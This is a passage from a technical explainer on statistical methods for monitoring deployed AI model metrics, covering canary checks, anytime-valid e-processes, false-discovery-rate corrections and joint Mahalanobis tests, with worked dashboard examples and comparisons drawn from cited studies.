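AI Stupid Level does not call this a false-positive rate, because some of the seven alerts may have been correct. An alert was uncorroborated if no known change in the model supported it, but a provider can change how it serves a model without announcing it or changing the version identifier. Calculating a false-positive rate would require a period in which the models were known to be healthy. The record also can't show how many real faults the detector misses. The tracker recorded four version changes in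 the 73 days and linked none to a decline, so there was no confirmed fault to test the detector on. The tracker's tasks have also changed since the record was published, so the current rate may be different.

To catch sudden failures, the site runs a faster check called a canary. Every hour, each model answers two fixed test questions twice. The site compares scores from the last 6 hours and the last 24 hours with those from the previous week, using Welch's t-test (a standard comparison of two averages). It raises an alarm if the score has fallen by at least 12 points with a p-value below 0.01. With 25 models and two windows, the site runs 1,200 tests a day. If the p-value were the only condition, healthy models would trigger roughly 6 to 12 alarms a day, though many would be repeats because consecutive hours share most of their data. The 12-point minimum removes many of these false alarms.

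The site's operators replayed past data with an artificial fall in the score from 100 to 50. The canary detected the fall in all 22 trials, with a median delay of four hours, but this is consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 85%. Because halving the score is an extreme fault, the result is only weak evidence of how the canary would handle a 15-point fall. The replay did not test the Page–Hinkley detectors.

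### Monitors that allow any number of looks

A CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but they continue for as long as the monitoring does. Anytime-valid methods give a stronger guarantee by limiting the chance that a healthy model is ever flagged. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a monitor as α-valid if that chance is at most α over an unlimited period. A team can then check the results as often as it likes without further correction.

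Many of these methods use an e-process, which is easiest to picture as a series of bets against the model's health. The team starts with a stake of 1. Each reading multiplies the stake by a factor that is large when the reading looks faulty and small when it looks healthy. The one requirement is that the factor must average no more than 1 for a healthy model, whatever has happened so far. The stake is then like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game, and Ville's inequality states that

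P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

If α is 5%, the alarm goes off when the stake reaches 20. The inequality holds because a gambler who plans to stop at 20 can't expect to end with more than the 1 they started with. If the chance of reaching 20 were above 5%, the gambler's expected final amount would be above 20 × 0.05 = 1. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses the same alarm rule to test economic forecasts.

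For the pass rate, one suitable factor is the likelihood of the reading after a 2-point fall divided by its likelihood for a healthy model. If readings follow a bell curve, this factor is e^(z − 0.5), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the reading is below 80% and e is about 2.718. On the example series, the stake is 5.5 after day 1, drops to 2.2 by day 3, and rises to 12 on day 5. On day 6 it reaches 22, which raises an alarm two days before the CUSUM does.

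The logarithm of this stake is a CUSUM measured in standard deviations, except that it isn't reset to zero when it goes negative. This makes a lifetime guarantee possible but delays detection. On a healthy metric, the logarithm falls by an average of 0.5 a day, so after 100 healthy days it is around −50. If the pass rate then drops by 2 points, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.5 a day and takes about 106 days to reach the alarm level.

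To avoid this, the team can split the initial stake among many bets that start on different days. If the bet that starts on day j gets a share of 1/(j(j + 1)), the shares add up to 1 and the guarantee still holds. A 2-point fall beginning on day 101 then takes about 24 days to raise an alarm, and a 4-point fall takes about eight, compared with ten and four for the CUSUM in the earlier table. The extra delay is due to the 5% lifetime limit. Farran combines many bets in a similar way to monitor whether a model's stated probabilities match what happens. On a standard simulated dataset, the monitor detected changes about as often as the best alternatives, but it took substantially longer when the change affected only part of the data.

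The guarantee covers the time up to the first alarm. If the team investigates, finds nothing and restarts the monitor, the new run has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. The guarantee also covers only one metric, so 40 monitors at 5% each could produce up to two false alarms on average over their lifetimes.

### Monitoring with a few human reviews

Some metrics need human judgement, such as the share of answers that contain made-up facts. People can review only a small sample, while a judge model can score everything but may be biased. Prediction-powered risk monitoring combines the two. The basic estimate is

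estimate = average judge score on all answers + average of (human score − judge score) on the reviewed answers

Suppose the judge flags made-up facts in 38% of all answers, and its rate on the answers that humans also reviewed is 10 points higher than theirs. The estimated rate is then 28%. The monitor computes an anytime-valid lower bound on the average rate since launch and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds a limit the team has fixed.

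GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a Python package, simulates 50 weeks with 100 conversations a week, of which people review 20. The true rate of made-up facts stays at 28% and the limit is 30%. Calculating a new confidence interval every week gives four false alarms, in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50. The anytime-valid monitor, set to allow a 30% chance of ever raising a false alarm, gives none.

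GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* repeats the comparison on 250 simulated streams of 100 batches each, with an allowed false alarm rate of 20% for every method. With repeated intervals, the share of streams with a false alarm exceeds 20% before the streams end. With the anytime-valid monitors, it stays close to zero. These monitors also detect sudden increases faster when they use the judge's scores than when they rely on human reviews alone. But a rate near zero when 20% is allowed means that the monitors are more cautious than they need to be, which delays real alarms.

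The tutorial's second simulation shows how long that delay can be. After week 15, the true rate climbs steadily from 28% to 63%. It passes the 30% limit in week 18, but the monitor doesn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the true rate is about 55%. Much of the delay arises because the monitor tracks the mean rate since launch, which still includes the early healthy weeks and is only about 36% by week 38. GLIDE argues that the late alarm is more trustworthy than the weekly intervals, which first gave an alarm in week 10, before the true rate had begun to rise. That is fair, but few teams would accept a 20-week wait to detect a fault that nearly doubles the error rate. A monitor that restarts at regular intervals, or gives more weight to recent data, would raise the alarm sooner.

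### When the guarantee fails on real data

Ville's inequality guarantees a limit on false alarms only when the monitor satisfies its conditions. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested whether a monitor did so while tracking the errors of three forecasting models on five real datasets, including weather, traffic and electricity use. Each alarm made the system adjust itself more aggressively. The allowed false-alarm chance was 5%, so at most about seven of the 135 runs should have raised an alarm if nothing was wrong. All 135 did, and some did so more than a thousand times.

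The monitor relies on its scores being exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. It measures how unusual a score is by ranking it among recent ones. If the scores are exchangeable, each rank is equally likely and the bets are fair. If high errors tend to follow high errors, several high ranks arrive in a row, and the stake grows even without a lasting change. Han and Qu ran the same code on artificial exchangeable scores, and at most one run in 60 raised an alarm, so a programming mistake is an unlikely explanation.

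Some of the alarms on real data may have been correct. Han and Qu added no faults to these runs, but they don't claim that weather or traffic patterns stayed constant. In a clearer test, they fed the complete system artificial data with no drift, only a smooth pattern plus independent noise. All 60 runs raised an alarm, the first within 67 steps. The system kept adjusting its forecasts, which could have made its errors dependent on one another. The test set-up could have done so too, because each forecast covered 96 steps and shared 95 of them with the next.

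Changing the alarm rule didn't help. Han and Qu replayed the real scores through detectors designed to control the average run length, and those also raised alarms in all 135 runs. During one disturbance in the weather data, the system's response to repeated alarms made one model's error about 12 times as large as it would have been without the monitor.

A dashboard can break the assumption in similar ways, because slow servers, weekly cycles and gradual changes in users' questions all make nearby readings resemble each other. Metrics that average the last 30 days are especially risky, because each reading shares 29 days of data with the one before. Multiplying the bets then counts the same evidence many times. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* deals with the same problem in forecasts that look more than one period ahead by splitting them into several separate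 sequences. A dashboard team can avoid this overlap more simply by giving the monitor each day's new results instead of a rolling average.

Han and Qu recommend testing any such monitor when nothing has changed and publishing the number of alarms. For a dashboard, a team could run the monitor on a frozen model's scores for several months. The team could also shuffle those scores many times and run the monitor on each shuffled version. If alarms are common in the real order and rare in the shuffled ones, the scores are not exchangeable, and the team can't rely on the monitor's guarantee.

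## Dividing a false-alarm allowance among many metrics

An anytime-valid monitor limits false alarms on one metric, but a dashboard with 40 such monitors can still raise more alarms than its team can investigate. To control the total, the team can decide how many false alarms it has time to investigate and use that number to set a limit for each metric.

### From an allowance to a limit

Suppose the team can afford to chase one false flag in 30 days. The dashboard takes 40 × 30 = 1,200 readings in that time, so the false-alarm rate per reading should be

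α = allowed false flags / (metrics × days) = 1/1,200 ≈ 0.0008

If readings follow a bell curve, this puts the limits 3.3 standard deviations (SD) from the mean. The pass rate has a mean of 80% and an SD of 2 points, so its limits are 73.3% and 86.7%. Other allowances give different limits, and the last column of the table shows how often the team would, under each set of limits, catch a 6-point (3 SD) fall in the pass rate.

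| False flags allowed on 40 metrics | α per reading | Limit | Sensitivity to a 3 SD fall, per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two a day | 5% | 1.96 SD | 85% |
| One a week | 0.36% | 2.9 SD | 53% |
| One in 30 days | 0.083% | 3.3 SD | 37% |
| One in 90 days | 0.028% | 3.6 SD | 26% |
| One a year | 0.007% | 4.0 SD | 16% |

The allowance is an average. If the metrics are independent and one false flag is expected every 30 days, 37% of 30-day periods have none and 26% have two or more.

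A threshold set in standard deviations (SD) means little until the team knows what false-alarm rate it produces. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for auditing clinical risk models, tried thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 SD on a cumulative chart in 48 test runs. Even at 4 SD, the chart raised a false alarm every 10 batches of patients on average. Raising the threshold to 8 SD increased the interval to 52 batches, but the chart detected 38 faults instead of 41. The average delay also rose from 1.46 to 2.87 batches, so a degraded model scored about 3,400 patients before the alarm instead of 1,800. *KAISEN* therefore recommends no default threshold and advises users to choose a target false-alarm rate first, then calibrate the threshold on data from their own patients, collected while the model was healthy.

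Wide limits also depend more on a good baseline than narrow ones do. If the team estimates each mean and standard deviation from only 14 readings, limits at 3.3 SD produce about eight false flags in 30 days instead of one. With 90 readings, they produce about 1.5. At 2 SD, a 14-day baseline raises the false-alarm rate by only about 60%.

### A larger share for critical metrics

The team could divide the allowance unequally, giving half to the ten safety metrics and half to the other 30. Each safety metric then has an α of 0.5/(10 × 30), or 0.0017, and limits at 3.1 SD. The others have limits at 3.5 SD. Sensitivity to a 3 SD fault rises from 37% to 44% on the safety metrics and drops to 32% on the others. The expected total stays at one false flag in 30 days.

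The gain is modest because the tails of a bell curve fall off steeply. In this range, doubling a metric's share moves its limits inward by only about 0.2 SD. Flagging a safety metric only when it gets worse has the same effect as doubling its share, because none of the allowance is used to flag improvements. Doing both brings the limit to 2.9 SD and the sensitivity to 53%.

The team must fix each metric's share of the allowance before seeing the results. If it gave the largest share each morning to whichever metric looked worst, false alarms would exceed the allowance.

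### Limiting the chance of any false flag

A team may care more about how many days have a false flag than about the total number of false flags. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false flag in a set of tests, here one day's 40 readings. Procedures that control this rate use p-values. A reading's p-value is the probability that a healthy metric would give a reading at least that far from its mean, so a reading 2 SD away has a p-value of 4.6%.

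With the Bonferroni correction and a permitted 5% chance of any false flag in a day, the team flags a metric if

p ≤ α/m = 0.05/40 = 0.00125

which corresponds to limits at 3.23 SD. The guarantee holds however the metrics depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

The Šidák correction instead solves the compounding formula for the rate per test:

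p ≤ 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m) = 0.00128

This gives an overall false-alarm rate of exactly 5% if the metrics are independent. With two-sided limits, the rate also stays at or below 5% when the readings follow a multivariate normal distribution, whatever their correlations, but it can exceed 5% under some other kinds of dependence. For 40 metrics, it lowers the limit only from 3.23 to 3.22 SD, so there is little reason to prefer it.

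Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni by always flagging at least as many metrics, without any extra assumption. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on. They stop at the first p-value above its cut-off and flag the metrics before it. With 40 metrics, the second cut-off is 0.00128, compared with 0.00125 under Bonferroni, so the two methods usually agree unless many metrics fail at once.

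### Limiting the share of false flags

If a bad update affects ten metrics, one extra false flag among ten real ones costs the team little. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false flags instead, counting the share as zero when there are none. In their procedure, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which

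p(i) ≤ i × q/m

where q is the permitted false discovery rate. It then flags the metrics at ranks 1 to i.

The procedure estimates the share of flags that are false at each cut-off, then picks the loosest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below q. For example, if the team flags each of its 40 metrics that has a p-value of 0.005 or less, it can expect at most 40 × 0.005 = 0.2 false flags. If four metrics are flagged, the estimated share is 0.2/4, or 5%.

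Here are the eight smallest p-values from an invented day on the 40-metric dashboard. The other 32 are all above 0.05.

| Rank | Metric | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful requests complied with | 0.0002 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | Coding tasks solved | 0.0009 | 0.00125 | 0.00250 |
| 3 | Maths problems solved | 0.0031 | 0.00125 | 0.00375 |
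| 4 | Median response time | 0.0058 | 0.00125 | 0.00500 |
| 5 | Cost per answer | 0.0060 | 0.00125 | 0.00625 |
| 6 | Harmless requests refused | 0.0190 | 0.00125 | 0.00750 |
| 7 | Reading questions answered | 0.0340 | 0.00125 | 0.00875 |
| 8 | Longest response time | 0.0480 | 0.00125 | 0.01000 |

With limits at the central 95%, the team would flag all eight metrics. With Bonferroni or Holm, it would flag two. With Benjamini–Hochberg, it would flag five, because rank 5 is the last rank with a p-value within its cut-off. Response time, at rank 4, is flagged even though its p-value is above its cut-off. A team that stopped at that first failure would wrongly leave out ranks 4 and 5.

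Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated their procedure with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. Nine of the 15 comparisons had p-values below 5%. The Bonferroni correction left three significant, which concerned allergic reactions and bleeding. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure also left the reduction in deaths significant, with a p-value of 0.0095. But their proof assumed independent tests, and deaths and bleeding in the same patients are unlikely to be independent.

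Later work extended the guarantee to a form of positive dependence. According to *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020), the guarantee then covers one-sided tests on positively correlated readings that jointly follow a bell curve. But some dashboard metrics get worse as others improve. For example, a stricter model refuses more harmless requests and complies with fewer harmful ones.

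If the metrics can depend on each other in any way, the false discovery rate can be up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times q. For 40 metrics this factor is 4.3, so a rate set at 5% could be as high as 21%. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure corrects for this by dividing q by the factor. On the invented day, it would flag only the harmful-request metric. Its cut-offs are stricter than Bonferroni's for the first four ranks, so it is a poor choice for a dashboard where faults usually affect only a few metrics.

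### A 5% false discovery rate on a healthy day

When nothing is wrong, every flag is false, so the share of flags that are false is 100% on a day with any flags and counts as zero on a day with none. The false discovery rate is the average of this share, which on healthy days equals the chance of at least one flag. Controlling it at 5% therefore means that at most 5% of healthy days have a flag. To allow one such day in 30, the team would set q, the target rate, to 3.3%.

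Even when a procedure controls the false discovery rate at q = 5%, far more than 5% of a year's flags can be false. Suppose a year has 360 healthy days and five days on which one metric has a real fault. Up to 18 of the healthy days will have a false flag. If each of those 18 days has one flag and the team also catches all five faults with no other flags, 18 of the year's 23 flags, or 78%, are false. The procedure still meets the 5% limit because the limit applies to the daily share of flags that are false, averaged over all days, and the 342 healthy days without a flag each count as zero.

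Benjamini and Hochberg explain that no procedure can limit the share of flags that are false when only days with flags are counted, because every flag on a healthy day is false. The share of a year's flags that are real, called the predictive value, depends on how often faults occur.

The error is easy to make because the false discovery rate often does describe wasted effort in a large batch. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) informally describes it as the share of investigation effort that a team wastes. In the paper's demonstration on a single batch of space shuttle data containing many anomalies, the target was 20% and 18% of the flags were false. A dashboard with no faults on most days is very different from such a batch.

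### e-values and Netflix's release tests

Wang and Ramdas's e-BH procedure controls the false discovery rate under any dependence. It replaces p-values with e-values, which average at most 1 for a healthy metric. The stake in an e-process is an e-value, for example. The team sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which

e(k) ≥ m/(kα)

and flags the top k metrics. With 40 metrics and an α of 5%, a lone metric needs an e-value of 800. Two need at least 400 each, and five need 160 each.

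If the team flags R metrics, each false flag adds 1/R to the share of flags that are false. A metric is flagged only if its e-value is at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/m times that e-value. A healthy metric's e-value averages at most 1, so each of the m metrics adds at most α/m on average, and the total averages at most α. This proof uses only averages, so it holds even when the metrics are dependent.

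In practice, e-BH needs strong evidence to flag a metric. Wang and Ramdas give 1/√p − 1 as a simple way to turn a p-value into an e-value. On the invented day, the smallest p-value, 0.0002, becomes an e-value of 70, and the team flags nothing. For a metric to be flagged alone, it would have to be about 4.8 SD from its mean. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH often keeps the false discovery rate far below its target, which reduces sensitivity. Wang and Ramdas offer a partial remedy: teams that know how their e-values behave on healthy metrics can multiply them by a factor, commonly between 1.3 and 10 in simplified examples. The choice of e-value matters a great deal, since *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) notes that both Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli are special cases of e-BH.

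The procedure makes more sense where evidence accumulates quickly. Lindon, of Netflix, describes release tests that compare a small random group of devices given a new version of the company's software with devices on the old version. One test may include hundreds of metrics that depend on each other in complicated ways, and data arrive continuously. Lindon recommends e-BH because it works despite both the dependence and the constant checking.

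Netflix's earlier tests of new software were valid for only one look at the data, but developers ran them repeatedly to find problems sooner, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022). The resulting false positives could erode trust in the tests and send developers looking for faults that did not exist. With tests designed for continuous checking, Netflix took about 65 seconds to detect a slower start to playback and 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some videos from playing. The older method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

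Each of those two cases involved a single metric, so they support the continuous tests but not the correction across hundreds of metrics. Lindon gives no false-alarm counts for the full system. The speed in those cases suggests why Netflix can use a strict procedure. With 300 metrics, a metric that is the only one to show a change needs an e-value of 6,000, whereas 20 would be enough if it were the only metric monitored. When data arrive constantly, reaching 6,000 may take only a little longer than reaching 20. On a dashboard with one reading a day, a bet that starts on the day the pass rate falls by 2 points takes about six days to reach 20 and 13 days to reach 800.

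### Control over an endless stream of tests

Online procedures treat all the tests a team ever runs as one growing set, which comes closer to limiting the share of false flags over a year. The simplest, alpha-spending, gives each test a smaller allowance than the last so that the sum never exceeds α. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) found in simulations that alpha-spending detected, on average, less than 20% of real effects at every setting.

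Other methods let the team earn back part of its allowance. It starts with a budget, spends some on each test, and receives more whenever it raises a flag, because a larger total of flags leaves room for more false ones. In LORD++, a widely used version, the cut-off for test t is

α_t = w₀γ_t + (α − w₀)γ_(t−τ₁) + α × (γ_(t−τ₂) + γ_(t−τ₃) + …)

Here w₀ is the starting budget and τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the times of past flags. The γ values are a decreasing schedule that sums to 1, with γ equal to zero before the first test after a flag, so each flag starts a new round of spending. LORD++ controls the false discovery rate at every point in time if the p-values from healthy metrics are independent of one another and of the other p-values. SAFFRON refines this method by adapting to the share of real effects, and ADDIS also discards very large p-values. Both need similar conditions for the same guarantee.

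These methods suit streams with frequent real findings, such as the tens of thousands of website experiments some companies run each year. On a healthy dashboard, the budget runs down. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) calls this "alpha-death". With a starting budget of 2.5% and the default schedule that Robertson and colleagues give, the first limit is about 3.2 SD. After 30 days without a flag, the limit is 4.9 SD, and the team would catch a 3 SD fault on only about 3% of days. After a year, it is 5.4 SD. The refinements don't solve this problem. In Robertson and colleagues' simulations, SAFFRON beat LORD++ only when more than 5% of the tests involved a real effect, while Rebjock and colleagues expect less than 1% in typical monitoring.

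Rebjock and colleagues' remedy is to gradually reduce the weight of old tests and old flags, which keeps the cut-off above a fixed minimum. If the weight of past tests falls by 1% with each new one and the smoothing constant in their formula is 1, a team with no recent flags can keep a constant cut-off of 0.05/100, or 0.0005. This is the same as a Bonferroni correction over 100 tests, which is two and a half days of readings. The guarantee then covers mainly recent flags, so on a mostly healthy dashboard the method has little advantage over a fixed allowance.

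### Limits from replayed history

Bonferroni is too strict for correlated metrics. Such metrics tend to cross their limits on the same days, so the share of days with a false alarm is lower than intended. The table assumes the same correlation between every pair of the 40 metrics.

| Correlation | Healthy days with a flag at 3.23 SD | Limit that gives 5% | Sensitivity to a 3 SD fault at that limit |
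|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 3.22 SD | 41% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 3.08 SD | 47% |
| 0.8 | 1.4% | 2.77 SD | 59% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.96 SD | 85% |

The last row is the worst case. Forty copies of one metric need no correction, so Bonferroni makes the false-alarm rate 40 times lower than the team wanted. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, a guide to the Python library Alibi Detect, gives the same bound for data with d features, where the rate can be up to d times too low.

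A team can find the right limit from a stretch of healthy history, without estimating correlations or assuming a bell curve. It converts every reading into standard deviations from that metric's mean, then records each day's largest deviation, in either direction, among the 40 metrics. These daily maxima already reflect how the metrics move together. If the team accepts a flag on 5% of healthy days, it sets one common limit at the 95th percentile of the maxima. If it accepts a flag on one healthy day in 30, it uses the 96.7th percentile.

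A stricter limit needs a longer history of healthy days. If healthy days are exchangeable, a new healthy day's maximum exceeds all n earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1). Hennhöfer and colleagues calculate p-values from a new score's rank among n healthy scores, so their smallest possible p-value is also 1/(n + 1). A 5% false-alarm rate therefore needs at least 19 healthy days, and a rate of one day in 30 needs at least 29. Setting a separate Bonferroni limit for each of 40 metrics from its own ranks would take at least 799 days at the 5% rate.

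These minimums give unreliable limits. With 19 days, the limit is the largest daily maximum. The false-alarm rate then averages 5% over many possible histories, but one team in ten would have a rate above 11%. With 199 days and the limit at the tenth-largest maximum, one team in ten would have a rate above about 7%. To be 90% confident that the actual rate is at most 5%, the team could use the sixth-largest instead, which lowers the average rate to 3%. As a rule of thumb, the history should be about ten times as long as the average wait between false alarms, or 200 days for a 5% rate and 300 days for a rate of one day in 30. Seldon recommends the same ratio for detectors that set their thresholds by simulation.

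The team should calculate the means and standard deviations from earlier days than the ones it replays. Readings are closer to a mean that includes them, so using the same days for both makes the maxima too small. With separate days, any error in the means and standard deviations affects the replayed readings as well as the new ones, so the limit allows for it. The team should also check which metric produced each day's maximum. One erratic metric, such as a response time with occasional huge values, can raise the limit for all 40. Taking its logarithm or giving it a separate limit avoids this.

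A team may learn little about the next version of a model from a long history of the last one. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, the researchers tried to fix their false alarms by measuring each training run from its own starting point. One of the three healthy runs stayed within the limits, but the other two still raised false alarms, after 140 and 240 training steps. The researchers concluded that two healthy runs were too few to show how far a third might stray. A team that updates its model every month may need to replay several versions, each measured against its own baseline.

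### What drift-detection software does by default

Drift detectors often test each new batch of data one column at a time, so false alarms add up across columns as they do across a dashboard's metrics. Alibi Detect's Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector uses a p-value threshold of 0.05 with the Bonferroni correction by default, according to Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.ks*. This limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per batch, across all columns. A team that runs the detector daily on independent columns should expect a false alarm about every 20 days, and fewer if the columns are correlated.

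The library's online detectors instead require the user to set an average run length, which the library calls "expected run time". This is another form of false-alarm allowance, and setting it means choosing the false-alarm rate directly.

Evidently AI's drift report instead tests each column separately, using a method that depends on the column's type and the number of observations. By default, it declares drift in the whole dataset only if at least half the columns have drifted. With 40 independent columns, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, this rule would essentially never flag a healthy dataset. If every pair of columns had a correlation of 0.5, it would do so on about one healthy day in 170. But severe faults in as many as 19 columns would not trigger the overall alarm, so a team that applied this rule to a dashboard would still have to watch its safety metrics individually.

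### The price in sensitivity

Singh warns that a correction reduces false alarms but also makes real faults harder to detect. The table shows how much harder when a Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false flag to 5% a day.

| Metrics | Limit | Sensitivity to a 3 SD fault | Sensitivity to a 4 SD fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 SD | 85% | 98% |
| 10 | 2.81 SD | 58% | 88% |
| 40 | 3.23 SD | 41% | 78% |
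| 200 | 3.66 SD | 25% | 63% |

On the 40-metric dashboard, the correction roughly halves the sensitivity to a 3 SD fault in one metric, from 85% to 41%. If the fault lasts, the team flags it after 2.4 days on average instead of 1.2, while false flags drop from two a day to one every 20 days. Most teams would accept that trade-off. The correction is less attractive for a 2 SD fault, where the average delay grows from two days to nine, and for a fault that lasts only one day, which the team may miss entirely.

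When a fault affects many metrics, Benjamini–Hochberg recovers some of the sensitivity lost with Bonferroni. In Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations of 4 to 64 tests, every method lost power as the number of tests grew, but theirs had more power than the two family-wise methods they compared it with. If a fault moves ten of the 40 metrics by 3 SD, Bonferroni flags about four of them and Benjamini–Hochberg about six. For a fault in one metric, the two have almost the same sensitivity because both apply the same cut-off to the smallest p-value.

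More precise readings help in every case. With Bonferroni limits, running about 900 questions a day instead of 400 would give the team a 90% chance of catching a 6-point fall in the pass rate on the first day. Removing metrics that nobody would act on also helps, though cutting the dashboard from 40 metrics to 20 lowers the limit only from 3.23 to 3.02 SD.

Small faults spread over many metrics remain hard to detect. If an update lowers all 14 ability metrics by 1 SD and their daily scatter is independent, the chance that any of them crosses its lower Bonferroni limit on a given day is only about 17%.

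## Testing the metrics together

The team can run a joint test to catch small faults spread over many metrics. The test checks whether the day's 40 readings are unusual as a set. It can also show that two metrics that normally rise and fall together have stopped doing so.

### One distance for the whole set

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, D, which the team calculates in squared form:

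D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of today's readings and μ is the list of their healthy means. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each metric varies and how each pair varies together. Σ⁻¹ adjusts for the variation that correlated metrics share. If the metrics are independent, D² is the sum of their squared distances from the mean, with each distance in SDs.

When healthy readings jointly follow a bell curve, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per metric. To flag 5% of healthy days, the team sets the cut-off at that distribution's 95th percentile, which is 5.99 for two metrics and 55.8 for 40. The daily version of this test is called a Hotelling T² chart, and *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) gives the same chi-squared limit.

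Suppose the dashboard's coding and maths pass rates have healthy means of 80% and 70%, and each has an SD of 2 points. Slow servers lower both, so their correlation, ρ, is 0.8. If z₁ and z₂ are the two readings in SDs from their means, the formula becomes

D² = z₁² + (z₂ − ρz₁)² / (1 − ρ²)

| Coding | Maths | Separate 95% limits | D² | Joint test (cut-off 5.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% (+1 SD) | 68% (−1 SD) | Both inside | 10.0 | Flag |
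| 75.8% (−2.1 SD) | 65.8% (−2.1 SD) | Both outside | 4.9 | No flag |

On the first day, coding is 1 SD above its mean, so the team would expect maths to be about 0.8 SD above its own mean, give or take 0.6. Maths is instead 1 SD below its mean, which is 1.8 SD lower than expected and three times that margin. Only 0.7% of healthy days have a pair of scores at least this unusual. On the second day both scores are low, though they often fall together, and about 9% of healthy days are at least as unusual. But a real fault that lowered both scores would look the same, so the joint test is somewhat less sensitive to shared falls.

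Medical researchers have used the method on real pairs of tests. High calcium normally suppresses parathyroid hormone, so a hormone level inside its own range can be abnormal when calcium is high. *Normocalcemic Hyperparathyroidism* took logarithms of both measurements and classed people as abnormal if D² exceeded 7.378. This cut-off would flag 2.5% of people if the logarithms followed a bell curve.

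### A simulation with two iron tests

Kutsal Mergen and Karahan (2025), in *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, compared joint and separate limits on simulated values of ferritin and transferrin saturation, two tests that doctors read together when they investigate anaemia. They based the simulation on results from Korean children and adolescents and included no separate group of ill people. At least one value fell outside its separate interval in 9.5% of cases when the correlation between the two tests was 0.3, and in 7.8% when it was 0.8. The joint method flagged about 5% at both correlations.

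That 5% follows from the choice of cut-off. Widening the separate intervals from 1.96 to about 2.2 SD would have given the same rate.

The study also reports accuracy, but it treats the joint method's results as the correct answers. The separate intervals' "sensitivity" of 87% at a correlation of 0.3 and 68% at 0.8 therefore measures only how often their results matched the joint method's. To show that the joint method improves diagnosis, the study would have needed patients whose illness had been established in another way.

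A second simulation tested the method on skewed data. The separate intervals flagged about 9% of cases at every intended correlation, and both values fell outside their intervals in only about 0.2% of cases. Uncorrelated values would give nearly the same figures, so the data seem to lack those correlations. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about metrics that are both skewed and correlated.

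### When a joint test detects more

The table compares a joint test with separate Bonferroni limits on 40 independent metrics. Both raise a false alarm on about 5% of healthy days. The last column gives the chance that at least one faulty metric crosses its limit.

| Fault | Joint test | Bonferroni limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD fall in all 40 metrics | 95% | 41% |
| 2 SD fall in ten metrics | 95% | 69% |
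| 1 SD fall in the 14 ability metrics | 41% | 17% |
| 3 SD fall in one metric | 25% | 41% |
| 4 SD fall in one metric | 48% | 78% |

On healthy days, D² averages 40, with a standard deviation of about 9. A fault raises that average by the sum of the squared shifts in the metrics, with each shift measured in that metric's standard deviations (SDs). A 1 SD fall in all 40 metrics adds 40, which is easy to detect. A 3 SD fall in one metric adds only 9, which can be missed because of ordinary variation in the other 39.

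Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, derive when each approach works best as the number of metrics, m, becomes very large. The chi-squared test is close to optimal when at least about √m metrics have shifted, and testing the largest single deviation works best when no more than about m^(1/4) have. For 40 metrics, these boundaries are about six for the chi-squared test and two or three for the largest deviation, but they are only a rough guide because the results are derived for very large m.

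For faults in between, Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend higher criticism. At each possible cut-off, the team counts how many readings lie beyond it, subtracts the number it would expect from a healthy model, and divides by the standard deviation of that count. The largest result across all cut-offs is the test statistic. Counting the day's flags, as the five-flag rule does, uses only one cut-off.

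Correlation between metrics can reverse the comparison. If every pair of metrics has a correlation of 0.5, a 1 SD fall in all 40 looks like an ordinary shared disturbance, and the joint test detects it on only 8% of days, compared with 19% for Bonferroni limits. But the correlation also makes each metric more predictable from the others, so the joint test detects a 3 SD fall in a single metric on 53% of days, compared with 41% for Bonferroni. A joint test is therefore best at finding changes that break the usual pattern among the metrics, and is unreliable for finding a general decline when the metrics share a lot of daily variation.

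### The data a joint test needs

For 40 metrics, the covariance matrix contains 40 variances and 780 covariances. With 40 or fewer healthy days, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the team can't calculate D². With a few more days, the team can calculate it, but the result is badly wrong because the matrix underestimates the variation in some combinations of metrics. The table shows how often the team would flag a healthy model using the standard cut-off of 55.8.

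| Healthy days in baseline | Healthy days flagged |
|---|---|
| 60 | 98% |
| 100 | 72% |
| 200 | 31% |
| 400 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 8% |

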